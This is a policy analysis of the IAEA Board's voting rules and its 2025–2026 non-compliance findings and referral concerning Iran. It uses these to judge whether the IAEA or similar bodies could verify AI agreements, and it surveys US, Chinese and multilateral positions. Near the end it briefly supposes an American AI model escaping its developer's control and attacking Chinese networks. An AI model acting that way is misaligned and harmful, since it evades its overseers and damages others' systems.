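Each year the outgoing Board gives ten seats to the members it judges most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. These rules currently fill 13 of the 35 seats. The other 22 members are elected for two years and cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. Each Board member has one vote and no veto.

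Governments have fought over this formula since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the IAEA's archives. During the drafting of the Statute in 1956, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Burma feared a monopoly, and Israel complained that no other major organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Members enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973. In 1984 they approved an amendment that made room for China among the reserved seats, but it took effect only in 1990. The further enlargement they approved in 1999 is still not in force. Reserving seats for the states that lead in AI would take the same kind of amendment, which could easily come too late for the AI work.

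### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, the Statute requires it to call on the state to correct the problem at once. The Board must also report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, but the Statute sets no deadline for doing so.

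The Board can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, it is enough that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Without this provision, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

The staff therefore establish the facts, which the Board then judges. The Statute protects the Director General from any single government much better than from a majority of them. It forbids him and the staff to take instructions from any government, and members promise not to influence them. But it also places him under the Board's authority and control, and the Board appoints him to four-year terms with the General Conference's approval.

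Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, wrongly claims that any resolution needs two-thirds of the 35 members. That would be 24 votes, more than any of the Board's recent resolutions on Iran received.

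### What the Board found, and when

Since 2019, inspectors have asked Iran to explain man-made uranium particles found at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. In May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that three of these places had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018. Iran then moved it, and the agency does not know where.

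The Board acted on this report on 12 June 2025 by adopting a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). It found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material "constitutes non-compliance" and that the agency could not rule out diversion to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said publicly that month that he had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. The Board put off reporting the non-compliance to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States.

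Three more resolutions followed, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed all four. The vote counts come from DW, JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025), the agency's own record and, for the September 2026 vote, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

| Date | Main decision | For | Against | Abstained | Opposed by |
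|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| 20 November 2025 | Asks for reports on Iran's enriched uranium and urges Iran to give access | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 10 June 2026 | Regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

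Two members did not vote in June 2025, Paraguay and Venezuela according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). On each later occasion, one member did not vote. The Board's membership changes only at the General Conference each September, so the same 35 states sat for the last three votes. The rise from 19 to 23 therefore came from governments that changed their vote.

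The Board's resolutions show that it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board "finds" non-compliance in that month's text and only "recalls" the finding in the resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and describes it as a result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites.

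The timing matters to the charge of politicization. The Board found Iran in breach the day before the first bombs fell, over questions that Iran had failed to answer for six years. If the Board had first found a breach in 2026, Iran could say that it was being punished for the effects of an attack on its own territory.

### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Their strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, though it allowed occasional visits to undamaged ones such as the Bushehr power reactor.

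In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the agreement after the Board's November resolution. The agreement might have produced some of the information the Board had demanded, but Iran had not yet let inspectors into those sites under it, so it is hard to know how much the agency lost through the resolution.

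The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. The fighting was flaring up again when the Board voted in September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and that Iran had struck American targets in Jordan. Iran said that inspections were impossible under these conditions.

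Before the first strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Its inspectors have not been able to check the stock since the strikes began. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it cannot account for the rest.

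The agency has since softened its approach. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). By then inspectors had visited only Bushehr, in September. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack. Iran also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

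The Security Council is unlikely to do much about the referral, because Russia and China can veto any new measure. Even without their vetoes, the Council would have less left to impose, because in September 2025 the Western powers used the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore six earlier Council resolutions on Iran, including sanctions. Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid, so the permanent members disagree about which resolutions are in force.

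### The objections and the Western reply

Iran, Russia and China issued joint statements before the votes of June and September 2026. The Iranian state-linked newspaper Tehran Times summarizes the June statement in *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. In that statement, the three governments condemned the attacks on facilities under IAEA safeguards, called Grossi's recent reports political and warned that another resolution would damage cooperation. In September they added that reporting Iran to the Council had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter.

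Iranian officials put the complaint about the attacks more sharply. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi called the Western resolution "an inversion of accountability", arguing that the states demanding access had bombed the sites and driven the inspectors out. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, repeated in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied any breach. He also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the September resolution or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That proportion is correct, but only three members voted no.

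The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the Board had no choice. In their joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they argued that "safeguards obligations are not optional" and that neither is the Board's duty to report a breach. A state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, even after an attack. In a second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the agency's view that no current technical or safety reason kept inspectors out. They also noted that Iran had not told the agency the exact location of its newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

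The Western reply is strong on the law, because under the Statute the Board "shall" report a breach, and Iran's agreement contains no exception for war. On the facts, Iran has a fair point about the bombed sites, but the attacks cannot explain why it gave no credible account of the uranium particles between 2019 and June 2025.

The same legal argument also weakens the Western position, because if reporting was mandatory, the Board neglected its duty for 15 months. The four governments acknowledge that the Board deferred the report in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. They were using the report as leverage, which may have been sensible diplomacy but made the timing of a mandatory referral a political choice.

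### Three things "politicization" can mean

The charge of politicization can mean that Board members vote with their allies whatever the evidence, that governments influence what the agency's technical staff report, or that a government uses a Board decision to justify something it does outside the agency, such as a military attack. An organization can have any of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ. Better inspectors, for example, would not stop members from voting with their allies.

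#### Voting with allies

The Iran votes look like alliance voting at first sight. Russia and China opposed every resolution, and the only other opponents were Burkina Faso and Niger, whose military governments are close to Moscow. A commentary on InDepthNews says the Board is becoming a "gaggle" of states arguing along factional lines, and partly blames the practice of filling seats with foreign ministry diplomats, who bring unrelated quarrels with them. Governments also lobby hard. Iran International reported that before a vote in November 2024, Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in six countries on the Board, including Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan, to argue against a Western resolution.

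Board members can vote across alliance lines, as they did in February 2006 when they first sent Iran's case to the Security Council. Russia and China were among the 27 members that voted to report Iran, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. India also supported the referral, but it had faced US pressure to do so. The US ambassador in Delhi had warned that Congress might otherwise reject a nuclear deal that India wanted.

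By 2011 agreement among the great powers had weakened. The Board found Syria in non-compliance over a building at Dair Alzour that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency thought was very likely an undeclared reactor. Seventeen members voted in favour, six voted against and 11 abstained, so the resolution passed with the support of less than half the Board. Russia and China voted against it. Friendship with Syria aside, they could argue that a ruined building was hardly a threat to peace. The Security Council took no action. In 2025 the agency reported finding uranium particles at a related site, which strengthens its original conclusion.

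China was the accuser in the dispute over AUKUS, the 2021 arrangement under which the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire submarines powered by highly enriched uranium. Standard safeguards agreements let a state remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection for use in naval reactors, but no state has yet done so. China says the transfer would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the three partners say they will agree on special arrangements with the IAEA. The Board has repeatedly debated the matter without voting on it.

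AUKUS also shows how governments change their view of who should decide, depending on where they expect to win. China has asked for a process run by the member states, because it does not want the three partners to settle the issue with the agency's staff. The partners would rather leave it to the staff and accuse China of politicizing a technical question. But China and Russia argue that the Iran issue should stay technical, while the Western powers insist on a decision by the Board.

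Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since March 2022. In September that year the Board voted 26 to 2, with seven abstentions, to call on Russia to leave. In March 2024 a similar resolution passed by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Russia and China cast the opposing votes both times. The evidence that Russian forces held the plant had not weakened in between, so the fall in support must have had other causes, such as changes in the Board's membership or fatigue with the war.

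In all these cases, alliances predict fairly well how the great powers and their closest partners vote. They predict the votes of other Board members less well, because those members often abstain and sometimes change position. Four governments moved towards the Western position on Iran between November 2025 and September 2026, while Iran was under attack and attracting considerable sympathy as a victim.

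#### Influence over the technical findings

This would be the most damaging form of politicization, because a body has little to offer if its facts are in doubt, but it is also the form with the weakest evidence.

Iran accuses the agency of biased reporting under Western influence, but its officials cite the same reports when the findings help Iran. In *Iran to IAEA Chief*, published by Orinoco Tribune, a website sympathetic to Tehran, Iran's mission in Vienna cites Grossi's reports as proof that Iran never diverted "even a single gram". The agency has also declined to guess at the size or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In a document quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, it said that it "cannot provide any information" on either, when a staff that wanted to make Iran look dangerous could have offered an alarming estimate.

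Governments do influence which questions the staff pursue. The Board requested the May 2025 report six months in advance, and the Western powers then used it to support the finding. In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution with the same title as June's, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which specified what Grossi's future reports must cover, down to centrifuge inventories. Rival states also supply tips. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear store in 2018, and samples that inspectors took there the next year contained uranium, so the tip was useful even though it came from a rival. But states with good intelligence services can direct inspectors' attention towards their enemies, and nobody provides comparable tips about Israel, which has never accepted inspections of its whole nuclear programme.

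The events leading up to the 2006 referral of Iran offer some evidence of independence. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had contradicted American claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In 2005 the United States tried to deny him a third term but gave up because it found too little support. The following year, Russia and China considered his reports on Iran credible enough to act on.

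The Syrian case relied more on outside information. Israel had destroyed the building, Syria had cleared the ruins, and inspectors visited the site only once, in June 2008. Their samples contained uranium particles, but much of the other evidence was satellite images and photographs from governments hostile to Syria. The agency therefore said only that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

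The IAEA has not yet made a finding on AUKUS that could be distorted. China nevertheless called a 2022 report by Grossi one-sided because he wrote in it that he was satisfied with how the three partners had engaged with the agency.

The pressure on IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia comes mainly from limits on their access. Inspectors have been stationed at the plant since September 2022, but Russian forces control where they can go and have kept them out of some areas. The agency reports attacks on the plant without saying who carried them out, which frustrates both Ukraine and Russia. Blaming one side would require evidence that the inspectors often cannot collect, and might also get them expelled from the plant. The WHO was in a similar position in Wuhan.

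Grossi's ambitions have added to the suspicion. Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, while he was still running the agency. By mid-November 2026, according to Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN*, he was second in the Security Council's straw poll, with nine votes encouraging him and four discouraging. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. All five also sit on the IAEA's Board, to which Grossi reports on Iran. Baghaei said in October that Grossi had not been independent at the agency and would find it hard to change, according to Jawa Pos' *Iran Ragukan Independensi Dirjen IAEA Rafael Grossi Jika Terpilih jadi Sekjen PBB*. China reportedly has reservations about his closeness to the United States. Russia thinks he exceeded his authority in Ukraine, where he led missions to nuclear plants and helped negotiate local ceasefires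 for repairs.

None of this shows that Grossi changed a finding to win votes, and his incentives conflict: a report that pleased Washington could lose him support in Moscow or Beijing. The Board also made its finding before his formal nomination, though after talk of his interest in the job had begun. But a Director General should not seek five governments' support for a higher post while judging a case that divides them, even if his reports are entirely correct.

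#### Decisions as a pretext

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in June 2026 whether the Board was again giving "political cover" for attacks. He said that American and Israeli strikes had followed the Board's June 2025 finding within 24 hours. Israel did strike within that time, but the United States did not strike until 22 June.

The timing is weak evidence that the finding led to the attack. Israel's prime minister later said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, long before the vote. The same resolution also called for a diplomatic solution. Still, a formal finding that Iran had hidden nuclear material made the attack easier to defend the next morning, whatever the governments that voted for the finding had intended. No IAEA rule stops a member from using a finding this way.

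The earlier cases give less support to the charge. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council imposed sanctions, as the Statute and the UN Charter provide. Israel bombed the Syrian building four years before the Board's finding and without giving the agency its evidence. The United States invaded Iraq although ElBaradei had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Governments that have decided to use force evidently do not need the agency's support. Nobody has used the AUKUS debates or the Zaporizhzhia resolutions to justify an attack, though Australia and its partners do cite Grossi's satisfaction in their favour.

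Iran also alleges that the agency passed Israel information identifying scientists whom Israel later killed. Grossi has denied that the agency leaked such information. Whether or not the allegation is true, a government that has seen what happened to Iran will hesitate to hand over a complete list of its sensitive sites and the people who work there.

### How an AI finding would fare

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), published nearly two years before the referral, examines how the IAEA and the similar Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with members accused of cheating. Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, values both for giving governments information they could not easily get elsewhere. But neither can enforce its findings, so the outcome depends on the most powerful states.

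His examples include a great power, Russia, and its ally Syria. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election the year before, but the OPCW opened no official investigation into the accusation and never reached a finding.

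Suppose states agreed to limit large AI training runs and asked the IAEA to check compliance. If its inspectors reported that a company in the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, had broken the limit, or that the company's government would not let them into a data centre, the Board could find a breach by a simple majority. Neither country could veto the finding.

The present Board would probably be harder on China than on the United States. The four Western sponsors of the September 2026 resolution had 13 co-sponsors, among them Japan, Canada, Australia and Italy. If all 17 held seats and opposed a finding against the United States, all 18 other members would have to vote for it to pass. In each of the Iran votes, only Russia and one other member sided with China. Those votes are an imperfect guide, because many governments willing to censure Tehran would hesitate to offend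 China, their largest trading partner. Even so, Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse a Board with these members the power to judge China.

An American ally might also get gentler treatment than a rival. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium years earlier. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were very small, so the leniency may have been fair, but Iran has cited the case ever since as a double standard. An AI body would face the same suspicion whenever it had to decide whether a breach was minor.

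After a finding, either leading AI power could use its Security Council veto to protect itself or an ally. The accused government could also retaliate against the agency by restricting inspectors, withholding its dues or leaving. The United States did something similar in 1982, when its delegation walked out and it suspended its participation for several months after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation.

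Inspectors' finding that a rival is complying might not protect an AI agreement either, because a new government in Washington could still decide that the agreement isn't worth keeping. Wasil points to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments.

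Wasil is more hopeful than these cases might suggest. He does not expect compliance to last forever, and he thinks it need not. An AI agreement would have served its purpose if it held long enough for researchers to learn how to build very advanced systems safely, which he suggests could take 10, 30 or 50 years. This standard is reasonable for the agreement as a whole but harder to meet in any one dispute. The Board took six years to get from the first uranium particles to a finding, and another 15 months to report it. A company that broke a limit on AI training could finish, copy and deploy its model within months.

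Some of the Board's problems come from its rules, and an AI function could have different ones. A fixed deadline for reporting breaches would stop governments from bargaining over the timing, but it would also stop them from offering a state more time. The staff could publish their factual conclusions before any vote, so that members could not suppress them. A rule could bar the head of the organization from seeking another UN post for some time after leaving. Inspectors could also keep the most sensitive information, such as the exact layout of data centres, on equipment that stays in the inspected country. That would reduce the risk of the information being used to plan attacks on the sites, but would make it harder for other governments to check the inspectors' work.

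## Whether the United States, China and other AI powers would accept these bodies

A government can want an AI function carried out but reject the organization that would do it, or accept both without agreeing to be bound by the results. The United States, China and Russia have taken similar positions toward the three existing bodies. The United States wants early warning of outbreaks but has left the WHO. The United States and China help pay for the CTBTO's sensors and use the readings, but neither has ratified the test-ban treaty that the sensors help verify. Russia and China take part in the IAEA's work as members but reject its Board's decisions on Iran.

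Neither the United States nor China appears to have taken a public position on giving AI work to the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO. The best evidence is their statements on international oversight of AI in general and how they have acted when others proposed it.

### American policy

The stated US policy is to reject international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and that the United States would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*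 (2026). "SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI of any kind.

In the same speech Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Ten days earlier, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he had said that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China. The two remarks make most sense together if he meant guardrails that Americans choose for themselves. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, in September he had brought together technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary safety code. His preference for voluntary rules at home makes him unlikely to accept compulsory ones from an international body.

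Trump is open to some kinds of international verification. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. But that plan would give inspectors AI as a tool, while an agreement on AI would have them examine American companies.

The Trump administration has treated the possible hosts unevenly. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations. The list omits the IAEA and the CTBTO. It also omits the WHO, but only because the United States was already leaving it. It includes the IPCC, the climate panel that Guterres and the Chatham House researchers had both suggested as a model for an AI body. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the review of other organizations would continue, so the United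 States could still leave the IAEA and the CTBTO. Their absence from the list suggests that the administration still finds their nuclear work useful, but not that it wants to give them more to do.

In February 2026, the United States voted against the proposed members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel cannot regulate anything. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 states approved the members. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Its 40 experts assess the opportunities and risks of AI, and Guterres described it in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* as a future "early warning system and evidence engine". American diplomats argued that the panel was an overreach and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

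Because the panel only writes reports, the vote suggests that Washington objects to the UN as a host as well as to binding rules, even for scientific assessment, the least intrusive of the four functions. Despite Washington's opposition, two American academics joined the panel, which published a preliminary report in July. In it, according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, the experts warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses and difficulties in controlling the technology.

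The administration is more comfortable in groups that it leads. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, which ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and the supply chains on which AI depends. Six of the nine partners are among the other AI powers compared earlier. The declaration does not cover checking whether AI systems are safe, but it shows that these governments will join an American-led arrangement on AI. China is not a member, and much of the declaration's purpose is to protect technology from countries such as China.

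American policy may also change. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is only one member of the opposition, but a host organization would have to last through several administrations, and past administrations have differed widely over the WHO.

### Chinese policy

China's stated policy is more favorable to an international body than that of the United States. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI. This is the closest either country has come to endorsing a host, but China did not name an organization or explain what powers the institution should have.

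China has started its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese officials proposed in 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump left before the leaders' meeting. According to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), Xi said WAICO could set governance rules and help make AI a "public good for the international community".

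Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Apart from China, Russia is the only one of these that the earlier comparison counted as an AI power. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent organization based in Shanghai that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and do not include inspections. There has been little public news of ratifications since July, so it is unclear when the agreement will take effect.

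Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, he said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO has 29 founders, which is far short of every nation.

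WAICO gives China less reason to want AI work at the IAEA. Through WAICO, China can discuss standards and help for poorer countries in an organization it founded, among governments that mostly do not side with the United States. At the IAEA, it would face a Board on which American allies hold many seats. But WAICO has no members with access to American companies' models or data centres. If China wants information about the strongest American systems, or to hold the United States to a limit, it needs an arrangement that includes the United States.

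Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently wants such a limit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the leading companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each side suspected that restraint would help the other. Until states agree on a limit, inspectors from any host body would have nothing to verify.

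Beijing's language has softened since then. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". In Shenzhen in November, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said they should work together to keep AI under human control. These remarks support exchanging information about risks but do not commit China to letting anyone inspect its laboratories.

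China tends to join international bodies and take part in their work but resist demands for access to its own territory, and its record in these three fits that pattern. It pays the largest dues in the WHO, but it withheld early virus sequences. It hosts CTBTO stations but, according to American officials, has kept sensors away from its test site. It opens to the IAEA only the civilian nuclear facilities that it chooses. The Trump administration is more willing to reject or leave the organization itself. An AI host could probably get China as a member more easily than it could get the United States, but it should not expect easier access to Chinese data centres.

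### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

So far the United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This made agreement easier but left out the AI policy that China resents most.

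At the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They published separate texts. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", a term the White House said both sides had agreed to use, while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. More seriously, it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

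Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Pre-release testing overlaps with scientific assessment and standard setting, and the alert channel is a form of incident notification. The administration is therefore willing to discuss parts of three of the four functions with its main rival, as long as no international organization is involved and nobody can issue a ruling.

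Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. President Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their published accounts. An unwritten understanding known mainly from one side's interview would be very hard to enforce. It is unclear whether the new dialogue has held a formal meeting of its own.

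The United States and China kept competing throughout. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

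Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin on 19 November. In their joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents did not mention AI. They committed to reforming the UN so that it could return to its "fundamental mission" of peace and security. They also called state consent "of paramount importance" and declared that the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction. That passage concerns courts and the immunity of officials rather than inspections, but an AI host that could find a great power in breach would have to overcome the same attitude in all three capitals.

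### Whether a bilateral channel replaces a host

A direct channel between the United States and China could make a host seem unnecessary. The two countries together have about 82% of the world's AI computing power, and their companies train most of the strongest models. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, a call from Washington to Beijing would be faster than a report through the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO. The two governments could also share information that they would never show to 180 members.

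But a channel between two governments would give countries such as Brazil or Kenya no right to hear about an incident that reached their hospitals or banks. It would also depend on relations between the two leaders. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed before the American government changed. An international organization has staff, a budget and routine meetings that can continue when relations are poor, as the CTBTO has shown.

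Talks between the United States and China could also help a future host organization. The two countries would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to compare test results, and the organization could use the same definitions. In September, Guterres said the countries with the highest capacity in frontier AI should begin this way, by establishing contact, exchanging information and agreeing on common guardrails.

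The Cold War offers precedents for both using an international inspector and doing without one. The United States and the Soviet Union checked the limits on their own arsenals without the IAEA, inspecting each other's missile sites under treaties of 1987 and 1991. But they wanted an international inspector for other countries. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the finished treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but exempted the two powers.

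If the United States and China followed this example, they would inspect each other, or not be inspected at all, and ask a host organization to monitor everyone else. Other governments would have good reason to refuse, because the AI systems that worry them most are in the two countries the host would not inspect. In 1968 the nuclear powers offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy and promised to negotiate on disarmament, but India still thought the bargain unfair and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

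For now the channel does little to prepare for a host, because the two governments have not published a definition of an incident or a common way of testing models. It substitutes for only one of a host's functions, incident notification, and only between the two governments.

### The call by 22 leaders

Many other governments want more than this. On 21 September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists some of them, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission.

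The signatories want AI companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider an international institution that would write standards, help with verification and convene governments once AI systems passed certain capability thresholds. The signatories thus support all four AI functions in principle, but their call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

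They also left the choice of host open. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA in an interview with the Norwegian newspaper VG, according to Anews. Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but that governments should keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because it belonged to the UN. DCNews, a Romanian outlet that relayed the interview, took this as a reference to Trump. Støre hoped that two smaller groups of large economies, the G7 and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject.

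The IAEA and the CTBTO might partly address Stubb's concern because, unlike the WHO, neither is a UN specialized agency. But the Trump administration objects to international control, and a host that could issue rulings on American companies would probably face that objection whatever its legal connection to the UN. Guterres welcomed the call and said that member states should build on existing international mechanisms. An existing body could therefore be the host, although neither he nor the signatories proposed one.

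The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories' countries have at most 18% of the world's AI computing power. These countries could begin assessing models and agreeing on standards, but could not verify a limit on the largest training runs.

Britain and France are less clearly opposed. Britain joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which suggests that it did not want to get ahead of Washington, though it has not given that as its reason. France is promoting its own "Paris Call for AI Security". President Emmanuel Macron told a UN summit by video in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Such a requirement could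 influence American companies that want to sell in Europe, even if their government refused to join any host. It would not affect a model that a company used only internally.

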